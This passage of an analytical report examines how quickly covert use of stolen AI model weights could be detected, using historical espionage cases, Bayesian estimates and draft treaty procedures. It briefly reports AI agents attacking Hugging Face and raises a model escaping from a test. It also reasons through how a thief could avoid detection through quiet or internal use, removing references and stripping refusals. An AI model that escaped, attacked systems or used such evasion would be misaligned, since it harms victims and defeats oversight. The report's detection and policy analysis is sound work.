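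In September 2018, Symantec told Microsoft about one of the Windows flaws that Bemstour used. Symantec published its full account in May 2019, two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw and just over three years after the first known attack, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that Buckeye had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing".

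The tools did not reliably identify the attacker either. Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, but somebody kept using Bemstour with different malware until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had changed its other tools or passed Bemstour on to another group.

In the second case, investigators found the copy early but did not recognise it as a copy for four years. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), from the security company Check Point, examines an attack program that gives a hacker full control of a Windows computer after a break-in. The defence company Lockheed Martin had found the program and told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017 and attributed the program to a Chinese group, APT31. Microsoft was right that APT31 had been using the program, but everyone wrongly assumed that APT31 had also discovered the flaw.

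Check Point named the program Jian. It contained an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. Itkin and Cohen searched collections of known malware for the same table and found it in files from the Shadow Brokers leak. One of these was EpMe, an NSA program from 2013 that attacked the same flaw as Jian.

Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so the researchers looked for similarities that the attack didn't require. Both programs laid out a block of data in the same way, though the attack depended only on the links between its parts. Both also named a window "h", used the same arbitrary print-job number and contained the same two meaningless characters. Changing these values in a reconstruction of EpMe didn't affect whether the attack worked. If each team had picked the two characters at random, the characters would have matched about once in four billion tries.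 A coincidence is more likely than that because the characters also correspond to a common sequence of machine code, but it is still very unlikely.

These matches showed copying, but not who had copied whom. To find out, Itkin and Cohen looked for signs that a programmer had worked with somebody else's code. Jian had special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. Those instructions made sense in the NSA's collection, because EpMe shared some of its code with another program that did attack Windows 2000. APT31's programmers had also renumbered some Windows versions but stopped halfway, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something. They had also left a note that wrongly called the flaw an "overflow".

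Check Point concluded from dates in the files that APT31 had copied EpMe in 2014 and was using the copy, Jian, by 2015. It published its findings on 22 February 2021. EpMe had been on the public internet for nearly four years by then, so the discovery was delayed partly because nobody had compared the two.

Buckeye probably built its versions of the tools from what the originals did on a network, much as a distiller learns from a model's answers. APT31 had the NSA's actual files, which is closer to having stolen weights. Check Point's evidence included leftover code for a 32-bit version of the attack, which a 64-bit program would never run. Someone who had only watched EpMe at work would have had little reason to include it. But APT31 could have obtained the files without breaking into the NSA, by capturing them when the NSA used them against a Chinese target.

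### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Analysts can also infer a secret programme that doesn't exist. In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, most American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein's government was restarting its nuclear weapons programme. The most important physical evidence was a large Iraqi order for high-strength aluminium tubes, some of which had been seized in Jordan in 2001. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

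The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists disagreed that the tubes were for centrifuges, because they were unusually narrow and thick-walled for that use and had the same dimensions as tubes Iraq was known to use for small artillery rockets. The department still accepted, based on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for such a programme inadequate.

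The majority had reasonably assumed that Iraq was hiding something, because it had run a secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors had then found it to be further along than American intelligence had thought. Analysts took purchases of magnets and machine tools, which have many ordinary uses, as further signs of enrichment. They took secretive buying as concealment of a nuclear programme, although sanctions also gave Iraq a reason to hide purchases of conventional weapons. When inspectors found nothing, analysts could take that as a sign that Iraq had become good at hiding.

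Treating these as separate signs made the case seem much stronger than it was. Suppose an analyst has five signs and believes each is twice as likely if Iraq has a nuclear programme as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds of a programme by 2⁵, or 32. But if the analyst finds the last four suspicious only because of the first, the odds should only double. Analysts could make the same mistake with an AI laboratory already suspected of theft, by counting its secrecy, its fast progress and its model's familiar phrases as separate evidence.

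International inspectors told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, questioned its scientists, and concluded in autumn 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

### How long it took, and what is missing

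Each lag in the table runs from the first relevant event until someone not in on the secret correctly understood what had happened, or until the truth became public.

| Case | Starting point | Correct explanation | Lag | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | 1941 | widely known in 1974 | about 33 years | blamed radar, direction-finding and captured keys |
| Soviet test | 29 August 1949 | announced 23 September 1949 | 25 days | had expected a bomb in mid-1953 |
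| Soviet atomic spying | telegrams of 1944 | August or September 1949 | about 5 years | discounted the value of spying |
| Buckeye | March 2016 | May 2019 | about 3 years | failed to notice the tools |
| Jian | 2015 | February 2021 | about 6 years | thought APT31 had found the flaw itself |
| Iraq's tubes | October 2002 | autumn 2004 | about 2 years | saw a programme that did not exist |

Investigators were quick only to detect a capability, and an atomic explosion is unusually hard to hide. They took years to learn that a secret had been copied, and effects alone were never enough to establish it. In one case they needed decrypted messages and a confession, and in two others they needed a leaked original to compare with the copy.

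Unlike Symantec and Check Point, a developer whose weights were stolen would already have the original, but it might never get the stolen copy to compare with it. Bemstour had to reach a target's computer to work, and there it could be caught and analyzed. A stolen model can stay on the thief's own servers and send out only commands or text, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Stolen weights also lose their value faster than most of these secrets. Reading Enigma messages was useful for as long as Germany kept using the machine, and knowledge of how to build a plutonium bomb stays useful for decades. APT31 had at least two years to use its copied attack before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. If analysts took three to six years to recognise a stolen model, as they did with the hacking tools, anyone could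 have downloaded a better model by then.

These cases are also a biased sample, because nobody can study a theft that was never discovered. The history of Soviet spying gives some idea of how much can be missing. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who, the telegrams show, had covert dealings with Soviet intelligence. But the codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic, so the unread messages probably mentioned many more. In 1996, Benson and Warner listed at least four Soviet sources at Los Alamos, but could identify one of them only by cover names. The NSA kept working on the telegrams until 1980, partly in the hope of identifying agents who remained unknown.

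Undiscovered thefts also make the known lags look too short. Suppose that ten groups steal a hacking tool and that investigators expose four of them, after one, three, four and six years. The average known lag is three and a half years, but most of the thefts are still secret after six. The missing cases also skew the picture of how thefts are discovered. If the Shadow Brokers had never published the NSA's tools, Symantec and Check Point would have had no originals to compare with the tools they found, and both groups that used those tools might still be credited with writing them.

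Mistaken suspicions can also go undiscovered. The United States learned it was wrong about Iraq's tubes by invading the country and searching it. Few investigators will be able to search a foreign AI laboratory that thoroughly, so a false accusation of theft might never be corrected.

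## How soon would signs appear, and which uses might never show?

Whether a stolen model's effects would reveal its use before freely available models catch up depends on what the thief does with it and how long each step towards recognition takes.

### The steps before anyone knows

The thief's engineers first have to get the copy running. This might take a few weeks, but that is only a guess because nobody has timed it for a stolen closed model. A hacking unit might then use the copy immediately, while a cautious spy service might wait until the developer releases the model, because evidence of the model's use could then also point to ordinary customers. Outsiders can't estimate how long the thief will wait. The detection lag starts with the first covert use.

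An effect then has to reach somebody outside, who has to keep the evidence, recognise that an AI produced it and work out which AI it was. A week after the agents' first action, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI identified the models as its own. The week is a fair guide to how fast a well-equipped victim can recognise an AI, though other victims may never notice one. The five days can't be used to estimate how long identifying a stolen model would take, because OpenAI identified its models from its own records.

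Even people who suspect misuse may take a long time to make their case in public. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Companies did not describe the practice in detail until February 2026.

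### How long for each use?

Signs can appear almost immediately when a model is used in a public product. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi and pressed for an explanation. On 20 March, a day after the launch, Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said that Composer 2 used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

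Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model, so heavy further training did not hide the product's origin. But leftover references revealed that origin, not the model's behaviour, and Cursor had little reason to deny it because it had permission to use the base model. A thief would remove such references and deny using the model. Together with Llama3-V, which its makers withdrew within about a week, the case suggests that a badly disguised product would be identified within days or weeks. A well-disguised one could take months of testing to identify, or the question could remain unresolved, as in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu, where an accusation came quickly but no agreed answer followed.

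For cyberattacks, the copied hacking tools show that identification can take years even when victims have the attacker's code. It might take only a few months if victims shared their logs and the developer was already looking for its model. No influence campaign shows how long outsiders take to identify a stolen model, so the estimates for that use are the weakest. All the ranges below are measured from first use.

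| Use | Time to recognise AI | Time to identify the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | none, the seller advertises it | 1 day to 4 weeks if badly disguised; 2 months to never if well disguised | cases for bad disguise, judgement for good |
| Cyberattacks | 1 week to 1 year, or never | 3 months to 6 years, or never | Hugging Face, copied hacking tools |
| Influence campaigns | 1 month to 1 year | 6 months to never | judgement |
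| Private research, weapons or intelligence work | probably never from effects | years, through people, or never | Soviet atomic spying, judgement |

The low figure for influence campaigns assumes that the developer put a mark in the weights before the theft and that a platform has already found a group of connected accounts. Unless both are true, it seems most likely that no signs would ever appear.

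These ranges assume that nobody has discovered the theft. If the developer knew about it, most of the lags would be shorter, because it could start looking for its model at once.

### Published estimates are about something else

The best-known estimate of how quickly a theft would be discovered is in AI 2027, a fictional but detailed forecast of a race between American and Chinese AI companies. In February 2027, Chinese agents copy a model of about three terabytes from an American company, taking about 4% from each of some 25 servers. The active part of the operation lasts under two hours. A monitoring program detects the unusual transfer early one morning, and the company tells the White House. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) allows more time and expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month.

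These estimates concern the theft, not its effects, and the scenario describes a fast theft with little attempt at secrecy. An engineer who carried a drive out of the building would not trigger a network traffic alarm. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is another scenario with an unsubtle theft. In it, the Chinese company adapts the stolen model for release under a new name, which is the easiest use to catch.

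Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have looked more closely at hidden projects, though they mostly avoid estimating how soon signs would appear. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat economic, scientific and military effects as only supplementary evidence. They warn that these effects might not be evident until the model has caused harm or given its user an unfair advantage, and that the delay could be longer if one organisation uses the model only internally. It could also be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from a forbidden AI or from ordinary work.

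Scher (2026) takes a similar view in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* of unexplained gains in capability. Such gains can justify an investigation, but inspectors need access to the model to measure them, so the method fails when the whole project is secret.

Research on facilities estimates how large a hidden cluster could be rather than how soon signs of it would appear. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a thief who needs only sixteen chips would be far below it.

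### When only people could reveal it

Outsiders don't see the model's answers when it is used for surveillance, weapons design or private research. They may eventually see something built with its help, such as a better missile, but they can't test that for the model's writing style. To discover the use, they would need someone who knows about it to talk, or they would have to read the messages of those involved, as American codebreakers did with the Soviet telegrams.

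Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in other fields and found that over 90% were insiders, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. It drew its cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it can't show how many secrets were never revealed.

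The number of people who know matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on several leading models, finding 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That gives a 25% chance that someone talks among 287 people, and 71% among 1,254. But a thief doesn't have to train the model, and twenty people might be enough to run a copy, which lowers the chance to 2%. The 0.1% is invented, and a spy service would choose people less likely to talk. Hundreds of others could use the model's answers without knowing where it came from, so they could tell a foreign government that their office had a very good AI, but not that somebody had stolen it.

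Some of the usual reasons for coming forward are also weaker here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies partly on whistleblowers because people in a secret project may fear what they are building. An officer who uses a stolen model to summarise phone calls has less to fear. Offers of money or safety might work better. Scher points to an American programme for reporting financial crime, which offers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests promising asylum to a whistleblower's family.

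*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will help counterintelligence services watch people, making it harder for CIA officers to meet their sources. It also warns that fabricators could use AI. A convincing internal memo about stolen weights might therefore be machine-written and sold by someone who had never seen the weights.

A government that gets a true report may have to wait before acting on it to protect the source, so the public could learn the truth long after the government did. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) deals with this problem for auditors, who can reveal which employee reported a company by when they choose to inspect it, or by choosing it at all. Similarly, an American official who accused a foreign laboratory a week after one of its engineers went on holiday might expose that engineer.

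Quiet use can also leave paperwork. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese army published over three years, and reports that the army is buying models distilled from American ones. Armies have to tell suppliers what they want, even for fairly sensitive projects. But a public tender is very unlikely to name a stolen model, and a spy service can buy a few servers without issuing a tender.

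### Would discovery come in time?

A simple calculation shows how the lag and the length of the lead interact. Treat discovery as equally likely at every moment, at a rate r of 5% a month. The chance that it has happened after t months is

1 − exp(−rt)

The chance of discovery would be 26% within six months and 45% within twelve. If the stolen model keeps its lead over freely available ones for eight months, the chance of discovery before the lead ends would be 33%. Half of all discoveries would take longer than 14 months.

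Both inputs are illustrations, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table gives the chance of discovery before the lead runs out.

| Monthly rate of discovery | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| 5% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| 15% | 45% | 70% | 83% |

The two hacking tools give a rough check on the rate. They went unrecognised for a combined total of about nine years, which is two discoveries in 108 months, or just under 2% a month. At 2%, the chance of discovery within eight months is 15%. This estimate rests on only two cases, and counting copies that nobody has found would lower it. On the other hand, AI companies and governments are now watching for theft, whereas few people were watching for reused NSA tools in 2016.

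A constant rate is also unrealistic at the start. If evidence takes three months to reach anyone who can interpret it, only five months of an eight-month lead remain, and at a rate of 5% a month the chance falls from 33% to 22%.

The formula's worst fault is that it makes eventual discovery certain. If half of all thieves instead used their copies in ways that effects can never reveal, and the other half faced the 5% rate, the chance of discovery within eight months would be 16%, and it could never exceed 50%. After two years, 77% of the thefts still secret would be of the kind that never shows. A lack of signs would by then be little evidence of whether anybody had stolen the weights. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) describes organisations making this mistake about insiders who betray them, underestimating the problem because the most capable insiders may never be caught.

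*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme as changing over time with the balance of technology between the two sides. The model is based on the practice of international inspectors, who aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. No evidence suggests that anyone could reach 90% for stolen weights. Inspectors can measure a declared stock of uranium and find that some is missing, but copying a developer's weights leaves the originals in place, so there is no shortfall to find.

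### Bold or quiet?

A thief can partly control how soon covert use is discovered, but limiting that use to avoid notice also reduces the benefit. For example, attacking hundreds of companies brings in more than attacking three, and also gives hundreds of victims a chance to notice.

Suppose a month of quiet use is worth one unit to the thief and has a 1% monthly rate of discovery, while a month of bold use is worth three units and has a 15% rate. Over an eight-month lead, quiet use brings 8 units with an 8% chance of discovery, and bold use brings 24 units with a 70% chance. These totals assume that the thief carries on after being discovered, which is possible because the developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's servers. Bold use is then the better choice unless the thief would lose more than about 26 units by being discovered, which is more than the total value of bold use.

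Discovery might harm the thief much less than that. In AI 2027, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on the Chinese company, but they do no serious immediate damage because it has already cut its computers off from outside networks. If discovery instead ended the benefit at once, for example because customers left, bold use would still bring in about 14 units on average and quiet use 7.7. Restraint therefore isn't obviously the sensible policy, though the numbers are invented and a government that fears sanctions or exposure of its spies may see it differently.

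A thief who hides may gain more than this suggests, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than developing a new one. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a related argument that, under a proposed agreement between the United States and China, a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That is plausible for a project that has to develop new frontier models, but less so for one that only runs a stolen model.

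Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One per cent of the central estimate is 6,600 chips. Even if each copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 needed 32 chips, twice as many as the Hugging Face user's setup, that would be enough to run about 200 copies, which together could read a great many intercepted messages.

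Some of the most valuable hacking work is also hard to detect. A state can install a foreign company's software on its own machines and have the stolen model search it for flaws, without touching a victim's systems. Months later, human hackers could use one of those flaws with ordinary tools, and the victim's logs would contain no sign of an AI. The state could also use the model to find and fix flaws in its own networks, which would not look like an attack.

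A thief could benefit from just testing the model. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what it could do, because outsiders couldn't try it. A government could use a few weeks of private tests to learn which of its own systems were in danger, then delete the stolen copy.

AI research falls somewhere in between. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. A small hidden team with a very good stolen assistant could work on ideas of that size without attracting attention. But many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips, which are harder to hide. The argument against covert projects is strongest when the team needs a large cluster to turn its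 ideas into a better model, and much weaker for a spy service that already has the servers it needs to read more telephone calls.

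## How sure could an analyst be, and what would that justify?

The probability that a suspicious product contains stolen weights depends on how likely theft seemed beforehand and on how often innocent products give the same result. Analysts know neither figure well, but they can still work out what would have to be true for a conclusion to hold. A government can also decide in advance how sure it must be before it asks a question, accuses a company or attacks a data centre.

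### The same match can mean 82% or 18%

Bayes' rule is the formula behind the earlier example of the leaking pipes. If T is theft and E is the evidence,

P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = P(T) / P(not T) × P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

The left side is the odds of theft after seeing the evidence. On the right are the odds beforehand, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

If a developer tests a rival's chatbot with SetPrint, the typo test that caught 40% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of 40. That would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of theft from 1% to 29%, or from 10% to 82% (odds of 1:9 become 40:9).

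Nobody has measured how often SetPrint flags a distilled model. If it does so 20% of the time and the analyst knows that the rival distils, the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2, and a match raises the probability of theft only from 10% to 18%.

The analyst often won't know whether the rival distils. Suppose the prior probabilities are 10% for theft, 60% for distillation without theft, and 30% for neither, and that the chances of a match in each case are 40%, 20% and 1%. The joint probabilities of each case and a match are then 4%, 12% and 0.3%, so the probability of theft given a match is 4/16.3, or about 25%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of a match under distillation.

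| Share of distilled models that match | Chance of theft after a match |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 14% |

In the last row, the test can't distinguish theft from distillation at all. The chance of theft still rises from 10% to 14%, because the match almost rules out a product with no connection to the original. A developer could replace the assumption with a measurement by distilling its own model into several others and testing them, and it should do so before accusing anyone.

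The starting probability of theft is harder to improve, since there are no confirmed cases to count. An analyst can instead calculate how high it would have to be to support a given conclusion. With a likelihood ratio of 40, a match makes theft more likely than not if the starting probability was above 2.4%. With a ratio of 2, the starting probability must have been above 33%. At a ratio of 2, the analyst would have to start out about 90% sure that a known distiller had stolen the weights to end up 95% sure.

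### Testing twenty rivals

A developer will probably test more than one product. If it tests 20 innocent ones at a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If all 20 makers had distilled the original, and the assumed 20% false positive rate for distilled models is right, the developer should expect four false alarms, and the chance of none is about 1%.

An accusation should state how many products the accuser tested, because a match from the only product tested is better evidence than a single match among 20. An outsider who hears only about the match can't tell these cases apart.

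The developer could use a stricter cut-off. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 20 products at 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, and it would then catch fewer than 40% of derived models. It would also be hard to check that the rate was that low, because SetPrint's benchmark has only about 1,660 innocent pairs, and a rate of 0.05% would produce less than one false alarm among them on average. The training-order test has an advantage here because its p-values come from a calculation. A p-value of 1 in 100 million, multiplied by 20 to account for the number of products, is still only 1 in 5 million.

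### When distillation causes both signs

Suppose that a rival's model has improved suddenly and also matches on SetPrint. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for these two signs is correct only if the signs are independent both among thieves and among everyone else. Distillation can cause both signs, so they may not be independent. The table shows 1,000 imaginary models, with invented rates.

| | Stolen weights | Distilled | Neither |
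|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Sudden gain | 60 | 150 | 30 |
| Match on the test | 40 | 60 | 6 |
| Both signs | 24 | 30 | 0.3 |

A sudden gain occurs in 60% of the stolen models and 20% of the other 900, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A match occurs in 40% of the stolen models and 7.3% of the others, a ratio of about 5.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 16, which would raise the chance of theft from 10% to 65%.

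About 54 models have both signs, and 24 of them are stolen, so the chance of theft is 44%, which is lower than the multiplication gave. The multiplication went wrong because a sudden gain makes distillation more likely, and a distilled model is more likely to match. American analysts made a similar mistake when they treated Iraq's purchases as separate signs of a nuclear programme. An analyst can avoid this mistake by giving distillation its own column.

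Evidence that distillation wouldn't produce would add much more than further signs that it could, such as a chatbot using Claude's favourite phrases, which would add little. Suppose investigators find that somebody secretly copied one of the developer's backups, and that this discovery is ten times as likely if this rival has the weights as if it doesn't. The probability of theft would then rise from about 44% (odds of 24 to 30) to about 89% (odds of 240 to 30).

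### What a quiet year is worth

The two copied NSA hacking tools suggested a discovery rate of just under 2% a month, or about 20% a year. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 laboratories have stolen weights and that 20 of those 100 show some sign of it within a year. Of the 980 laboratories that show no sign, 80 have stolen weights, so a year without any sign lowers the chance that a laboratory has stolen weights from 10% to about 8%.

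If 90% of thefts came to light within a year, the same silence would lower the chance to about 1%. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against theft when somebody has looked hard. A developer that has put thousands of questions to every rival's product and found no sign of its model has useful evidence, at least about public products, while a government that hears no rumours about a spy agency's private servers has almost none.

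### Setting the explanations side by side

Analysts rarely have measured rates for every sign, so they also need a way to compare explanations using rougher judgements. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, describes his best-known method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A group of people with different outlooks first lists every explanation they can think of. They then list the evidence and arguments, and draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They use the table to find the evidence that best separates the explanations, a property Heuer calls "diagnosticity".

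For a rival's new chatbot, the table might look like this.

| Evidence | Stolen weights | Distillation | Own work on a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain in capability | expected | expected | possible |
| Answers resemble the original's | expected | expected | unlikely |
| Heavy traffic from the maker's accounts | possible | expected | unlikely |
| Uses the original's unpublished tokenizer | expected | unlikely | unlikely |
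| Strong trace of the original's training order | expected | unlikely | almost impossible |

Looking only at the column for stolen weights can mislead, because nearly everything fits it. The sudden gain and the resemblance fit distillation just as well, so an investigation should focus on the last two rows.

Heuer's reason for starting with the list of explanations is that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities and can't choose the right one if nobody has proposed it. For example, neither of Hugging Face's two guesses in July allowed for a developer's own model escaping from a test, so comparing them more carefully would not have helped.

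*Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of the book, advises analysts to pay special attention to evidence that makes an explanation less likely, and to check whether different assumptions would change the conclusion, especially assumptions about what another country sees as its interests. For example, an analyst might assume that a careful state would never put a stolen model into a public product. That analyst should start with a lower chance of theft for a public chatbot than for a spy agency's private system. If the assumption is wrong, the analyst will dismiss good evidence of theft.

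### Putting the doubt into words

An analyst who has reached a figure of 18% or 82% has to explain it to people who will act on it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive ties each expression of likelihood to a range of probabilities, and the table's last column shows where some of the results above would fall.

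| Term | Range | Examples from this section |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% | about 1% after a quiet year, if 90% of thefts would have shown |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 18% after a match from a known distiller; 8% after a quiet year, if 20% of thefts would have shown |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 25% if the rival may or may not distil; 44% after two related signs |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | 55% after a match, if the test flags 5% of distilled models |
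| likely | 55–80% | 65% after wrongly multiplying those signs |
| very likely | 80–95% | 82% after a match, ignoring distillation |
| almost certain | 95–99% | none |

Changing one assumption about distilled models can move the same match from "very likely" to "very unlikely". When a judgement depends this much on an assumption, the directive requires analysts to state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also consider other plausible explanations and say what new information would change their minds. Here, that could be test results from deliberately distilled models.

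Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids agencies from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A report on the chatbot might read: "It is unlikely that the product contains stolen weights. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nobody has measured how often distilled models match." Here "low confidence" means that the estimate could easily move in either direction, though a reader who remembered only that phrase might think it meant theft was improbable.

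The terms for confidence are less exact than those for likelihood, so two agencies that both report "moderate confidence" that a laboratory stole weights may not mean the same thing. A research brief from National Intelligence University finds that the 2007 version of the directive didn't define confidence levels, which left agencies to use the term inconsistently. The 2015 version lists factors that confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but doesn't say where moderate confidence ends and high confidence begins. ODNI approved another revision in June 2023, according to the government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*.

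Analysts also have to deliver a judgement in time for someone to act on it, and the directive tells them not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. Both duties weigh against waiting for more tests. A full training-order test could take about nine weeks, a quarter of an eight-month lead.

### How sure is sure enough?

ODNI's standards don't set the probability at which a government should act, because that depends on what the action costs if the suspect is innocent. Let p be the chance of theft, B the benefit of acting if there was a theft, and C the harm of acting if there wasn't. Acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

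p > C / (B + C)

The ratios of harm to benefit in the next table are invented, but their order is hard to dispute.

| Response | Harm if innocent, for each unit of benefit if guilty | Chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | 0.02 | 2% |
| Ask privately for an explanation | 0.05 | 5% |
| Demand an inspection | 0.25 | 20% |
| Accuse publicly | 3 | 75% |
| Impose sanctions | 9 | 90% |
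| Sabotage | 49 | 98% |

On these figures, a match from a known distiller, with an 18% probability of theft, would justify a private question but fall just short of justifying an inspection. If the analyst forgot about distillation and reported 82%, the government would make a public accusation. If 18% were the correct figure, about 82 of every 100 such accusations would be against companies that had not stolen the weights.

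A falsely accused company can lose customers and suppliers, and its government may retaliate. The accuser also loses credibility, so fewer people will believe it when it catches a real thief. To persuade anybody, an accuser may have to publish its trigger questions or part of its training order, which would help future thieves defeat the tests. The American agencies' September 2026 advisory, which named six companies for distillation, could rely largely on account traffic, but someone running a stolen copy leaves no such traffic.

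Missing a real theft also does harm, because the developer doesn't look for the leak and the thief can return for the next model. The harm from one stolen model falls as open-weight models catch up with it, but each new theft renews the harm. Officials who think a rival is eight months behind may also leave power companies and hospitals less well protected than they should be.

Some of the best responses don't harm the suspect. A developer that sees even a 2% chance of theft can search its access records, change its credentials, check who has handled backups and plant a mark in its next model. A government can warn likely targets of cyberattacks without saying whose model it is worried about. These steps limit the damage from an undetected theft, so there is less pressure to accuse somebody on weak evidence.

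Sabotage, at the other extreme, requires the most certainty, partly because it would often achieve little. Kimi K3's files fit on a portable drive, and a thief can keep several copies. Suppose only one attack in ten would destroy the last copy, and the attack brings no other benefit. The expected benefit in the table's last row would then fall to a tenth of its value, and the probability of theft needed to justify an attack would rise from 98% to 99.8%. No single test of a finished product comes close to supporting that much confidence.

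### How a treaty might handle suspicion

Proposals for international AI agreements have had to specify what happens between the first suspicion and a penalty. None is mainly about stolen weights, but their procedures could apply to a secret copy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let any member raise a concern about another, which would then have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation.

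If the explanation didn't settle the matter, a member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each member would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Intelligence agencies would supply much of the information, and a central office would collect it.

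The treaty would instead require "credible evidence" for cyberattacks, seizures of chips or military strikes. These would be a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop. MIRI attaches no probability to either phrase, so the draft leaves open whether a match that gives a probability of 18% would count as credible information, or whether anything below 98% would count as credible evidence.

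Under a treaty of this kind, running a stolen model could be a violation even if nobody proved theft. The treaty would prohibit unmonitored clusters with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100 chips, which puts the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's files take up 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone holding the whole model in the memory of unmonitored chips would break the rule, whoever owned the weights. Removing the model's refusals would be much less likely to break a rule, because even a billion tokens of further training, on a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token, takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the amount at which the treaty would require monitoring.

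The weakest point is the approval of inspections, which would require every member of the Executive Council to agree. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but a country might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

Baker and colleagues, whose advice isn't tied to one treaty, suggest responding to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, then investigating the particular organisation or site more closely than would be practical everywhere. If doubt remained, inspectors could seek access to more sensitive information and, in extreme cases, demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues note that intensive checks also give honest members a reason to keep their records in order.

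Their last suggestion is to impose a partial penalty, or a full one only some of the time, to deter a country from hiding a serious violation among many small doubtful ones. That makes sense when the doubtful incidents are independent and continue to accumulate. It is a bad rule for a single match that implies an 18% chance of guilt, because more than four in five of those punished would be innocent. The researchers also list national intelligence work among six main methods of checking compliance, but they rate its effectiveness as unclear and note that other countries would find it hard to verify.

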